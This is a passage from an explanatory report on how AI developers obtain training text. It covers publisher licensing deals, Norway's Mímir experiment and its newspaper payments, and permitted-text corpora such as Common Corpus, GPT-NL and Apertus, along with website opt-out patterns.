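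News publishers sell text in more languages. OpenAI has deals with News Corp and the Financial Times, and Value the Markets' *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp* also lists deals with Axel Springer in Germany, Le Monde in France and Prisa Media in Spain. In Australia, Nine Entertainment signed Microsoft's first deal for news content in the Asia Pacific region.

Some publishers in the Global South have also made deals. Folha, which publishes in Portuguese, has agreements with Google and OpenAI. OpenAI has also signed with India's two largest newspaper groups. Tobitt cites a report that the publisher of the Times of India could receive around $5 million a year and the Indian Express Group $3 million. News Corp's deal with OpenAI could pay about ten times as much as the Times of India's publisher would receive and 17 times as much as the Indian Express Group would.

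Both Indian groups publish their best-known papers in English, but they also publish in Hindi and Marathi. The deals would add much more to OpenAI's coverage of Indian languages if they include the Hindi and Marathi papers. Even then, a Hindi paper from a national group may report little from districts where people mainly speak a smaller language. Tobitt highlights no new deals with African publishers, and mentions the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil because it is suing OpenAI.

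Well-known national papers in major languages other than English can find buyers, as the deals with Folha, Le Monde and Prisa show. Courtney Radsch's *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) describes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English as effectively absent from the market, which is too broad for the last group. Smaller outlets do have much less chance of finding a buyer. More than 30 local newspaper companies in the United States, with 400 titles between them, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their work.

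### Why negotiation costs favour large catalogues

Lawyers have to draft a contract, staff have to check which rights the publisher holds, and someone has to deliver the files in a usable format. Much of this costs about the same whether the deal covers twenty books or twenty thousand:

net income = (number of works × price per work) − cost of making the deal

Suppose making a deal costs a press $100,000, an invented figure, and each monograph sells for $550, Haynes's middle price. A press with 20 monographs would receive $11,000 and lose $89,000, while a press with 20,000 would receive $11 million and spend less than 1% of it on the deal. Buyers have reason to prefer large catalogues for the same reason, since they could get 100,000 books through five contracts with big publishers or 5,000 with small ones.

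Services like Nexus reduce these costs by selling many publishers' works together. But the 41 publishers in Nexus have an average of about 2,400 books each, so the service may not reach the smallest presses. The Reuters Institute reports that news publishers in various countries have also formed organizations to bargain together. Collective licences could spread the costs over many more rights holders.

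Negotiation costs affect which cultures a model covers, because small catalogues often contain books that larger publishers don't publish. A press that publishes poetry in Welsh or histories of a single town may own the only digital copies. Jia and Nagaraj's results on Books3 suggest that models gain most from little-read books like these, but a buyer who judges a catalogue by its number of titles or words has no particular reason to look for them.

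### From training licences to retrieval use

Publishers increasingly sell text for retrieval. Haynes explains that the price per work fell as training deals multiplied, and that prices and the number of deals have since levelled off. Publishers now expect to license fewer works at higher prices, for retrieval or for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small specialized dataset.

In August 2026, Google announced a partnership with book publishers. *Expert Intelligence* (Johnson and Houghteling, 2026) describes how people can add e-books to Gemini Notebook, a tool that answers questions about documents the user chooses. The partnership started with more than 100,000 books from publishers including Penguin Random House, Macmillan, Bloomsbury, De Gruyter Brill and O'Reilly Media. Users must buy each book from Google, and anyone they share a notebook with must buy their own copy. The books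 are in English and mostly non-fiction, according to Militot (2026) in *La nueva herramienta de IA de Google consigue el beneplácito*, written for the Spanish edition of Publishers Weekly. In October, Google added textbooks from the Indian publisher S Chand and from OpenStax, a US provider of free textbooks, according to Venkatraman (2026) in *Gemini Notebook makes hundreds of textbooks available to help students learn*.

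Training and retrieval use affect a model's answers in different ways. If θ stands for the model's internal numbers, the probability of an answer is:

- after training on the text: P(answer | question; θ′), where θ′ is the new set of numbers
- with retrieval: P(answer | question, retrieved passages; θ)

Training on a text changes the model itself, so the text can slightly affect answers on many subjects, though usually no one can trace its influence. In retrieval, software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the question. These passages can strongly affect that one answer, but they don't change the model.

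A model that retrieves articles from a Marathi newspaper covering Pune could tell someone when the city's water supply will be cut off, and link to the article. Retrieval would not improve the model's Marathi, or lead it to name Pune when someone asks for an example of a city short of water. Training on many such newspapers might do both. Retrieval also depends on the search software finding the right article, which is harder in a language the software handles poorly.

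Retrieval makes errors easier to correct. When a flawed paper is retracted, or formally withdrawn, the publisher can delete it from a retrieval collection at once, but a model already trained on it may keep repeating its findings. Ithaka S+R asks how a retraction would reach such a model. However, a retrieved text has no effect unless the software looks it up, which is a drawback for anyone who wants their tradition to shape a model's judgements. A model could quote a religious scholar accurately and still rely on its training when it gives moral advice.

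According to Gizmodo's *Penguin Adds a Do-Not-Scrape-for-AI Page to Its Books*, Penguin Random House uses the copyright pages of its books to forbid AI training. But it joined Google's partnership, in which every reader has to buy the book. Other publishers are suing Google. The Association of American Publishers describes a complaint alleging that Google trained its Gemini models on pirated copies and on books it had received for limited uses such as Google Books.

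Websites have less control over retrieval than book publishers do. Digiday notes that Google's opt-out for training does not necessarily keep an article out of AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. A newspaper could therefore opt out of training and still lose visitors who read the summary instead of the article.

Radsch rejects treating training and retrieval as separate markets. She argues that a retrieval system works only because its model has already learned to read and summarize, partly from text that publishers weren't paid for. Paying only for retrieval would leave that earlier use unpaid. She also reports that publishers with AI deals at first received more clicks from AI products than publishers without deals, but that this advantage had nearly vanished by the end of 2025, as click-through rates fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

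### Accuracy, consent and who can afford to buy

Publishers argue that licensing gives developers accurate text, checked by editors and peer reviewers, in clean digital files and with the owner's permission. Kissner quoted one of Wiley's customers as saying "Gold in, gold out." The UK Publishers Association adds that a growing licensing market weakens the case for letting developers train on copyrighted works without permission. However, the association represents the sellers, and a rising number of publishers with deals is a poor measure of how many books or languages those deals cover.

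Permission often comes from the publisher rather than the writer, as Taylor & Francis authors found. HarperCollins's opt-in shows that a publisher can ask authors first, at least for selected books, but also how much this can add to the price. Developers who want cheap text therefore have a reason to prefer publishers that already hold the rights.

Haynes warns small publishers that intermediaries selling on their behalf, including Wiley, keep part of the revenue and often reserve the right to build their own AI products from the text. A small press might still do better with an intermediary, since it may have no other way to reach a large developer.

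The cost also limits who can train on licensed text. Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, argues that individually negotiated deals will leave such text to the largest AI companies unless all developers can get access on standard terms. Discounts would only partly help smaller developers. For books that are already free to read online, Haynes suggests charging a start-up $22.50 each for permanent training rights, compared with $150 for a large technology company. At the lower price, 100,000 of these books would still cost $2.25 million.

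## Norway's test of licensed books and newspapers

In 2024, the National Library of Norway and two universities ran a project called Mímir to measure how much books and newspapers improve an AI model. They trained models with and without text controlled by Norwegian publishers and compared them. The government then used the results as grounds for paying newspapers.

### Why Norway could run the experiment

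Norway's legal deposit law requires publishers to give the National Library copies of what they publish. *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*, published by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes collecting and preserving this material as the library's legal task. The library has scanned nearly all Norwegian books and about 85% of the country's newspapers. A deposit library also receives cheap thrillers and parish histories, whereas Harvard's collection depended on what its librarians chose to buy.

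Few other collections of Norwegian text are comparable. Researchers at BI Norwegian Business School and Oslo Metropolitan University searched the pirated Books3 collection for Scandinavian books, according to Digi.no's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* (2026). They found books by only 27 Norwegian authors published in Norway. The fantasy novelist Margit Sandemo was represented most.

Norway also had a way to pay large numbers of authors at once. Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers, already had an agreement that lets people in Norway read scanned books published up to 2005 on the library's website. The agreement is an extended collective licence, under which a contract signed by a representative organization also covers rights holders who are not its members, so the library doesn't have to find and ask every author.

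In November 2023, Norwegian rights holders asked the government for compensation for the use of their work in training AI. The government wanted evidence before negotiating and gave the National Library of Norway the job of producing it. The project began in January 2024 and had six months to finish, according to the library's technical report, *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024).

### How the researchers compared the texts

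The library and language technology groups at the University of Oslo and NTNU built two corpora. The base corpus had 40.1 billion words, mostly from the web. The extended corpus had 82.1 billion, because it added all the books and newspapers available in the library's digital collection. Most web pages are in copyright, although the library describes the base corpus as mostly free of copyrighted material. The experiment therefore tested the value of text that publishers control, not of copyrighted text in general.

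The team trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts):

- Four core models, two on each corpus. One of each pair started from scratch and the other from the existing parameters of Mistral 7B, a model that the French company Mistral released in 2023.
- Nine further versions of the base model that had started from scratch. Each received extra training on a different selection of the publishers' text, such as fiction or newspapers.
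- Four versions of the core models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

They then ran 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills: sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), fairness and truthfulness, reading comprehension, world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, Norwegian language, summarization, translation, and variation and readability.

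### Newspapers helped most, and fiction lowered the average

The table shows how average scores changed relative to the base model that started from scratch.

| Text added | Words added | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the extended corpus | 42.0 billion | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.51% |
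| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced almost all of the gain. Adding 12.4 billion words of nonfiction books raised it by only 0.15 percentage points, even though the same books helped on their own. A model may learn much the same things from both sources, at least as far as these tasks can measure.

Fiction was the only selection that lowered the average. The model trained on it wrote the most varied text but did worst on grammar and punctuation. The team called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate. His novel *Septology* runs for hundreds of pages without a full stop, so it would score poorly on a test of standard punctuation.

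### Why the gain nearly vanished with Mistral

Among the models trained from scratch, the one that used the extended corpus ranked above the base model in all nine skills. Among those that started from Mistral, the extended model ranked higher in four skills, lower in three, and tied in two. The team called the difference between the Mistral-based models very small and had not tested whether it was statistically significant.

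One explanation is that Mistral had already been trained on similar text. The company has not disclosed its training data, so the team was less certain of its conclusions about these models. Books3 could have supplied few Norwegian books, but news sites and other web pages might have supplied more Norwegian text. The other explanation is that Mistral had learned general skills, such as summarizing and reasoning, from its mainly English text, and that these carried over to Norwegian. A model trained from scratch would have to learn those skills from the Norwegian corpus, so it would benefit more from good prose.

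The rankings fit the second explanation fairly well. The Mistral-based model trained only on the base corpus ranked above the model trained from scratch on the extended corpus in six of the nine skills, including world knowledge. The exceptions were Norwegian language, summarization, and variation and readability. For most skills, starting from a foreign model helped more than adding 42 billion words. The team also found that starting from a mainly English model hurt performance on some tasks.

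The advantage of the extended corpus also shrank after instruction tuning. Training a model to follow instructions may make up for part of what a weaker pretrained model lacks. The team still concluded that the basic advantage came from the pretraining text, since instruction tuning improved all four core models.

### Weaknesses in the design

The 6.73% gain can't all be credited to Norwegian publishers, because the extended corpus added more than their text. The library's selection of books and newspapers contained 26.1 billion words, but the extended corpus was 42.0 billion words larger than the base. The difference included additional text in other languages, which could have improved translation and perhaps other skills.

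Repetition differed too. Each core model trained for 64,000 steps of about 2.5 million words:

64,000 × 2.5 million = 160 billion words

That is about four passes through the base corpus but only two through the extended one. Models usually learn more from new text than from text repeated several times, so the extended model might have improved with 42 billion new words of almost any kind. A better comparison would have added the same amount of other text to the base corpus, though that much would be hard to find in Norwegian.

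The results for separate selections avoid these two problems, because all nine versions started from the same base model. But each version received 10,000 more training steps than the base model it was compared with. None used those steps to continue training on the base corpus, so some of the gains could come from longer training alone. This affects the comparison between newspapers and fiction much less, since both versions received the same number of extra steps.

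Fiction had a different disadvantage, because the team repeated the smaller selections to fill the same amount of training. Training covered the fiction more than five times and the newspapers only about twice. The team could instead have removed one type of text at a time from the extended corpus and trained a new model on the rest, but it estimated that this would take about five times as much computing power.

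The averages are also hard to interpret because they combine different kinds of score. Some tasks count correct answers, while others measure how closely a translation or summary matches a human one. Readability scores depend on sentence length and the share of long words, and shorter sentences aren't obviously better. For each task, the team also kept the best result from several prompts and different numbers of worked examples. This reduces the risk of underrating a model because of an unsuitable prompt, but some scores may be higher by chance.

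Few of the tasks tested what novels might teach, such as dialogue, irony or a consistent narrator. The team acknowledged that it had no good way to assess creative writing in Norwegian, which often requires human judges. The result for fiction is good evidence that novels did not help with routine tasks, but little evidence of whether they would help a model write a story.

### Fairness and truthfulness are not the same as values

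The fairness tests measured bias by characteristics such as race, gender or ethnicity, and the truthfulness tests measured whether models gave accurate information. The team ranked the four core models on both together. When the models were trained from scratch, the extended model came second and the base model third. When they started from Mistral's parameters, the base model came first, but the text beside the rankings contradicts this and names the extended model as the leader. These results don't show whether Norwegian books and newspapers make a model more or less fair.

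Combining the two measures can also hide opposite changes. A model that became more accurate and more prejudiced might keep the same score.

Even a clear improvement would not show that a model had acquired Norwegian values. Two models could avoid stereotypes equally well and still give different advice about prison sentences, wealth taxes or oil drilling. None of the nine skills covers such judgements. To test for these values, researchers would have to ask the models moral and political questions and compare their answers with those Norwegians give in surveys.

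### Rights holders reconsidered their agreements

The results affected what text the library could use. *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025), from the National Library of Norway, explains that the library had made agreements over the years that let it use publishers' material for language technology. Most of these agreements date from before chatbots, when language technology usually meant tools such as spelling checkers and speech recognition. After seeing the Mímir results, some rights holders interpreted their agreements more narrowly. The project dropped about a billion words of newspaper text from the version it released.

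Their reaction is understandable, since the project had just shown that newspapers were the most useful material it tested. Measuring the value of a text can therefore make the text harder to obtain. Other researchers who use the released version will not have exactly the same corpus that was used for the published scores.

### What Norway agreed to pay for

Norway took time to settle on compensation. On 1 March 2025, officials were still working out principles for agreements with rights holders, according to *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* (2025), a page from the Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet). During 2025, the government asked the National Library of Norway to build national models and negotiate with rights holders, according to the library's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026).

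The library and Kopinor signed a contract on 19 December 2025. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) gives its terms, and the preamble cites Mímir as establishing the "substantial value" of protected text. The contract covers newspaper text at least a year old. It excludes photographs, magazines, the weekly press and specialist publications, so a trade journal for fishermen would be left out even if it used words that newspapers rarely print.

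Newspapers can withdraw only from future training. Under the contract, it is essential to the library that the remaining text be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If many newspapers in one region or language left, the library could ask to renegotiate or end the agreement. This protects the corpus against one kind of selective withdrawal, although the contract sets no numerical threshold for representativeness.

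The state pays 45 million kroner a year, adjusted for inflation, or roughly $4.5 million at ten kroner to the dollar. The corpus for one of the library's 2026 models includes 3.54 billion words of licensed newspapers before repetition. If that were everything the money bought, the price would be:

45 million kroner ÷ 3.54 billion words = about 0.013 kroner per word

A book-length text of 90,000 words would cost about 1,140 kroner ($114) for the year. This is close to the lowest price Haynes reports for permanent rights to a book, but Norway pays every year. If the agreement ends, the library keeps the right to distribute models it has already trained.

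Some of the money reaches the people who wrote the articles. Kopinor's payments for September 2026 included the first 45 million kroner, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. In November, the newspapers' trade association, MBL, announced in *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026) that the money was ready to be distributed. *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* (Greger, 2026) reports that journalists who write for the newspapers covered could receive up to about 10,000 kroner each before Christmas.

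The library may share the finished models but not the newspaper corpus. Users may not try to make a model reproduce its training text or use it mainly to replace the newspapers' services. Companies can use the models commercially, but the National Library of Norway (2026) acknowledges that these restrictions keep its licence from meeting the standard definition of open source.

### The national models

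In May 2026, the National Library of Norway (2026) released Borealis, a family of models built on Google's Gemma 3. Each model came in two versions. The only difference was that one was also fine-tuned on about 10,000 tasks made from licensed newspapers, in which the model had to write headlines and opening paragraphs. The versions trained on these tasks did slightly better on some measures. The library expected larger differences once it used the newspapers for pretraining.

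It did so for the models launched on 10 August, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. Two ministers attended the launch, where speakers presented the project as language policy as much as technology policy, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026). Sigma2 runs the national supercomputers used for the project.

A preview of the next generation followed on 21 August. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, a page from the library's AI laboratory, breaks down the model's corpus by source and language, in words. The table below gives some of the main sources. "After repetition" counts text again each time the developers duplicated it to give it more weight.

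| Source | Words collected | Words after repetition | Share after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large web collections | 23.6 billion | 29.6 billion | 62.3% |
| Licensed newspapers | 3.5 billion | 6.4 billion | 13.5% |
| PDFs from the web | 4.6 billion | 5.9 billion | 12.4% |
| Scanned books | 0.4 billion | 0.8 billion | 1.7% |
| All sources | 35.9 billion | 47.6 billion | 100% |

Much of the extra weight given to newspapers went to text in Nynorsk, the less used of Norway's two official written standards. Nynorsk made up 9% of the licensed newspaper text, and the developers repeated it ten times to bring it almost level with Bokmål, the other standard. Across the whole corpus, repetition raised Nynorsk's share from 3% to 23%.

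The newspapers added almost no text in the Sámi languages, which the government had also asked the library to cover. They contained only 24,164 words identified as Northern Sámi, the most widely spoken of these languages, out of more than 42 million in the whole corpus. Ávvir, a Northern Sámi newspaper, would print that many words within a few issues, so the shortage doesn't come from a lack of Sámi journalism. Most of the Northern Sámi text in the corpus came from the web and from a collection made for language technology.

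The scanned books in the new corpus are a tiny part of the library's collection. Mímir used 18.1 billion words of books, about 49 times as many as the scanned books contain. More than a quarter of the scanned text is in Danish, which was Norway's written language until the nineteenth century. This suggests that much of the text is old enough to be out of copyright.

Mímir's results are a reason to expect only a modest benefit from the newspapers. In 2024, the added text made little difference when training started from an existing model, and the library built the new model this way, on Google's Gemma 4. The Dutch GPT-NL project instead trains from scratch on permitted text. Starting from an existing model costs less and probably gives Norway a better model. The page for the August preview has no benchmark results, so readers can't tell from it whether pretraining on newspapers made the larger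 difference that the library expected.

Building on Google's Gemma also limits the claim that these models respect copyright. The contract's preamble criticizes global technology companies for relying largely on the unlawful use of copyrighted works, but another clause excludes any training a model received before the library obtained it. Norwegian newspapers are paid for what the library adds, while writers whose work Google may already have used get nothing under the agreement.

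### An agreement for books without funding

Kopinor and the library have also negotiated an agreement for books, but it can't take effect without funding. The government's 2027 budget proposal, presented on 7 October 2026, continues the newspaper payments but includes no money for books. In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), addressed to culture minister Lubna Jaffery, the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and an organization of nonfiction writers and translators accuse the government of stopping halfway.

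The three organizations argue that books add long connected texts, complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and literary expression that newspapers can't replace. They also cite Mímir as proof that books and newspapers improve models. The project's results support them only in part on nonfiction, which raised the average by 3.22% when used alone but by almost nothing when newspapers were already included. The project found a decline for fiction. The organizations have an obvious financial interest in the agreement, but they are right that short news articles are a poor substitute for whole books if a model must follow an argument over hundreds of pages.

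Norway has so far paid for newspapers, the type of text that did best in the experiment. The ranking may have influenced that choice, but Norway could also have paid for newspapers first because their agreement was ready sooner. If the government uses Mímir to decide whether to fund books, it will be judging novelists' work with an experiment that had no good test of creative writing.

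## Corpora limited to permitted text: Common Corpus, GPT-NL and the Swiss opt-out study

A developer that won't pay large publishers or copy without permission has to decide what counts as permission. PleIAs, a French AI company, uses only works that are out of copyright or carry an open licence, which lets anyone reuse them on stated terms. GPT-NL, a Dutch public project, applies a stricter version of this rule and adds some text under contract. The Swiss team that built the Apertus models accepts any public web page whose owner has not opted out. The choice has a large effect on quantity. PleIAs collected about 2 trillion tokens, while the Swiss team trained Apertus on 15 trillion.

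### What Common Corpus contains

PleIAs's collection, Common Corpus, has 517 million documents. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, divide it into six parts.

| Part | Tokens | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886 billion | 44% | Old books and newspapers |
| Open Government | 407 billion | 20% | Patent documents, laws, court rulings, company filings |
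| Open Code | 283 billion | 14% | Computer programs |
| Open Science | 281 billion | 14% | Research papers and theses |
| Open Web | 73 billion | 4% | Wikipedia, YouTube transcripts, Stack Exchange |
| Open Semantic | 68 billion | 3% | Facts from the database Wikidata, as simple phrases |

The US Patent and Trademark Office accounts for 200 billion tokens, a tenth of the corpus and more than its German, Spanish and Italian text combined.

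English makes up 48% of all tokens, French 14%, German 6%, Spanish 2% and Latin 2%. Smaller languages are well represented if a government publishes in them. Maltese has about half a million speakers but 3.6 billion tokens, more than Chinese (2.2 billion) or Hindi (0.5 billion), probably because the European Union publishes its laws in Maltese.

Open Culture, the cultural part of Common Corpus, depends on what libraries had already scanned and were willing to share in bulk. The Library of Congress offers about 150 billion tokens of raw text from its digitized American newspapers. The French national library supplied 289,000 books and nearly three million newspaper and periodical issues. Sets of mainly English or French text make up more than three-quarters of Open Culture. The Danish set has 0.5 billion tokens, equivalent to about 4,000 modern books, and the Arabic set has 0.3 billion. Apart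 from a collection of New Zealand newspapers, PleIAs took this material from institutions in the United States and the European Union, so a book scanned only in Cairo or Delhi was unlikely to be included.

Dates vary by source. The company filings run from 1993 to 2024, and the American newspapers from 1690 to 1963. For Dutch, Polish, Danish, Czech and several other languages, PleIAs kept only books and periodicals published before 1884. European copyright runs for 70 years from the author's death, a date that PleIAs often couldn't find, so it allowed for authors who lived another 70 years after publication:

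2024 − 70 − 70 = 1884

The rule is safe but excludes more text than it needs to. For example, a Dutch novel from 1900 whose author died in 1920 has been free to use for decades, yet it is missing from the Dutch set.

PleIAs also altered some of the old text with OCRonos, a model it built on Meta's Llama 3 to correct scanning errors. On badly damaged pages, OCRonos may write something plausible instead of restoring the original, so some of the supposedly historical text may come from a modern model. A separate filter looks for racist, sexist and otherwise harmful passages, which are common in books and newspapers this old.

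PleIAs trained two small models on the corpus. The larger, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, almost level with the 79.9% of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size. It did less well on two tests of everyday reasoning, where guessing would score 50%. It chose the right ending for a story 52.6% of the time and the right cause or effect of an event 54.1% of the time, compared with about 59% on both for Gemma. None of the three tests covers recent events or particular places. Langlais and colleagues call their models comparable to others of their size, which is true of grammar but overstates the reasoning results. They also acknowledge that 2 trillion tokens are enough only for small models.

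### How GPT-NL assembled a Dutch corpus

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, is building GPT-NL with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which provides computing for Dutch universities. The government has allocated €13.5 million to the project, according to TNO's *GPT-NL*. The team trains the model from scratch to avoid building on an existing model trained on text of unknown origin.

Common Corpus has only about 8 billion Dutch tokens, many of them from before 1884, so the GPT-NL team built its own collection. The collection, described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), contains 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of computer code, and 48 billion of German and Danish, mostly German. The team added German and Danish because training on related languages can help a model learn a language from less text.

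The team rejected open licences that forbid commercial use, so that companies could train commercial models on the corpus. It also rejected licences that forbid adapted versions, because a court might treat a model as an adaptation of its training text. Finally, it rejected "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. These rules excluded a great deal of text, including Wikipedia, which has a share-alike licence.

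Very little of the web met these rules. A tool that searches pages for open-licence notices found 2.76 billion Dutch tokens in seven Common Crawl archives. Some notices applied only to a photograph or an icon, and others had the wrong terms. After the team filtered the results and checked the largest sites by hand, about 0.04 billion tokens were left.

The table groups the Dutch part of the corpus by type, using the token counts that van Oort and colleagues give for each collection.

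| Type of Dutch text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government, parliament, court and EU documents, and Belgian company bylaws | 24.6 billion | 68% |
| YouTube transcripts translated into Dutch | 6.2 billion | 17% |
| Library and archive collections | 4.1 billion | 11% |
| Sentences made from Wikidata | 1.3 billion | 4% |
| Everything else, including school materials and web pages | 0.2 billion | under 1% |

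Papers from municipal and provincial councils supply 14.1 billion tokens. They cover budgets and building plans in detail and in formal language. The archival material is more varied and includes letters and old newspapers, but all of it is at least 100 years old. The team ran its own text recognition on scans from the Utrecht archive. It kept some collections despite the large amount of offensive material in them, because they also record Dutch history.

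The project generated a fifth of its Dutch text. The team translated English and Spanish YouTube transcripts with MADLAD-400, an open translation model from Google. This adds informal speech by many different people, but probably few of them were talking about the Netherlands. A program also turned each Wikidata entry into a sentence, such as one giving King Willem-Alexander's title as Prince of Orange. Microsoft's Phi-4 model then reworded the sentences, which still read less naturally than human writing. The Wikidata text was partly a replacement for Wikipedia, but it provides isolated facts without the explanation in an encyclopedia article.

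Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the public corpus has little recent information. To fill this gap, the team signed contracts with a national consortium of Dutch news publishers and other partners, which supplied about 25 billion more Dutch tokens. GPT-NL uses these tokens for training but does not publish them. They make up roughly 40% of the Dutch total of about 61 billion. Norway pays its newspapers a fixed annual sum, whereas TNO promises rights holders part of GPT-NL's revenue and a say in its future through a "Content Board". Their earnings will depend on how many customers the model attracts.

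The team also wants GPT-NL to work mainly from documents supplied by users or search software, rather than from what it learned in training. Formal Dutch is good preparation for summarizing a council report but less useful for a conversation about a television programme.

### The Swiss experiment with and without opted-out sites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer loses by respecting opt-outs. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a set of English web pages from Common Crawl that a filter had rated as educational. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file on the day it visits, but its archives go back to 2008, and many sites added restrictions later. The researchers checked each site's file as of January 2025 and removed every document that it blocked for at least one of about a dozen AI crawlers. The resulting compliant corpus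 had 8% fewer tokens. News, science and health sites lost the most, and the share of personal blogs rose.

They then trained one model on each corpus. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers call the difference the data compliance gap:

gap = score with the full corpus − score with the compliant corpus

Averaged over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus scored 42.5% and the compliant model 42.8%, a gap of −0.3 points. The compliant model leads only because of Winogrande, a test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to. It scored 57.5% on that test, and the other model scored 52.2%. Without Winogrande, the model trained on the full corpus leads by 0.3 points, but both differences are too small to matter.

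These models were also too weak for some of the tests to show whether the training data made a difference, because both were mostly guessing. Both scored 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, and about 20% on a five-option commonsense test, where guessing gives 20%. On a separate set of factual questions, the compliant model did worse than the other model with information from tables and lists and with false claims designed to mislead it.

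To see what would happen if all news publishers opted out, Fan and colleagues removed another 1,158 news publishers' sites, about 4% of the remaining tokens. The average score hardly changed, at 42.6, and scores on questions about political claims and changing facts did not fall. This is partly because blogs and other sites that did not block crawlers had copied news articles. Even in the compliant corpus, 0.267% of documents shared a long identical passage with a New York Times article, compared with 0.354% in the full corpus.

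The loss was clearer in medicine. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion compliant tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the blocked sites from one field. Including the medical sites, among them WebMD and the JAMA Network of medical journals, raised the model's score on questions from biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter version of the experiment, the biomedical score did not improve. Medicine may stand out partly because its blocked sites held about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science.

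A final test used 1,000 questions about New York Times articles. The model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9% correctly and the model trained on the compliant corpus 27.5%, while guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 89.8%. Both small models had learned almost nothing from the articles, so the experiment can't show how much a large model would lose without them. Fan and colleagues raise the same concern about size, but still recommend that developers respect opt-outs.

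### Apertus at full scale

Apertus, released in September 2025 by a team led from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, applied this approach to much larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team ranked websites by how much text each supplied and looked up the robots.txt files of the top million English and top million non-English domains (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025). If a site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, they deleted its pages from every crawl since 2013. They kept a site's pages if they couldn't find a robots.txt file.

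The opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages, so a corpus that started as 60% English would end up 59% English. The developers' decision to give about 40% of the training text to other languages, 1,811 languages in all, affected the language balance far more.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe Apertus as the strongest fully open model (one with public training data and code) on multilingual tests at its release, though in their abstract they write more cautiously that it "approaches" the best results among such models. In several settings it also beat models whose developers had released the finished model but not the data. These scores show that a large model can respect opt-outs and still compete with other open models of its time. The team did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered text, so the scores don't show how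 much the opt-outs lowered performance, if at all.

A site can also block AI crawlers from text that its licence allows others to reuse. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, blocks AI crawlers, so the Swiss filter removed it. Its users' posts carry a share-alike licence, so PleIAs included them, while GPT-NL's rules would exclude them. BioMed Central, one of the medical sites that block crawlers, publishes research under licences that allow reuse. A developer could respect its robots.txt and lawfully get many of the same papers elsewhere, which might close part of the medical gap.

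### Which sites opt out

The 8% cut matters mainly because it affects some kinds of sites more than others. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the million most-visited websites in August and September 2025, along with 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning. The table shows how many blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler.

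| Type of site | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Top million sites | 10.6% |
| Top thousand sites | 25.2% |
| Shopping sites | 4.0% |
| Education sites | 9.0% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| Outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Outlets rated low for factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral outlets | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 4.1% |

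A newspaper that sells its reporting has a reason to block crawlers, while a site that wants to spread a message may welcome them. In FineWeb, the larger dataset behind FineWeb-Edu, text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% of tokens in the first 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Opt-outs probably contributed, though the web also changed in those years. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no general decline in quality. The share of FineWeb that passed the educational filter rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

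Opt-outs also affect developers unequally. The Wall Street Journal, Bild and Le Monde have licensing deals with OpenAI, so they admit its crawlers and block others. A small developer that respects robots.txt therefore cannot use text that is available to OpenAI.

Site owners often don't choose for themselves whether to opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million websites in five countries in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. Most of that difference comes from Shoptet, a company whose software runs many Czech and Slovak online shops. In August or September 2026, Shoptet apparently began opting its customers' shops out by default, by adding a line to their robots.txt files. That line accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones. Without it, the Czech rate would be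 0.84%.

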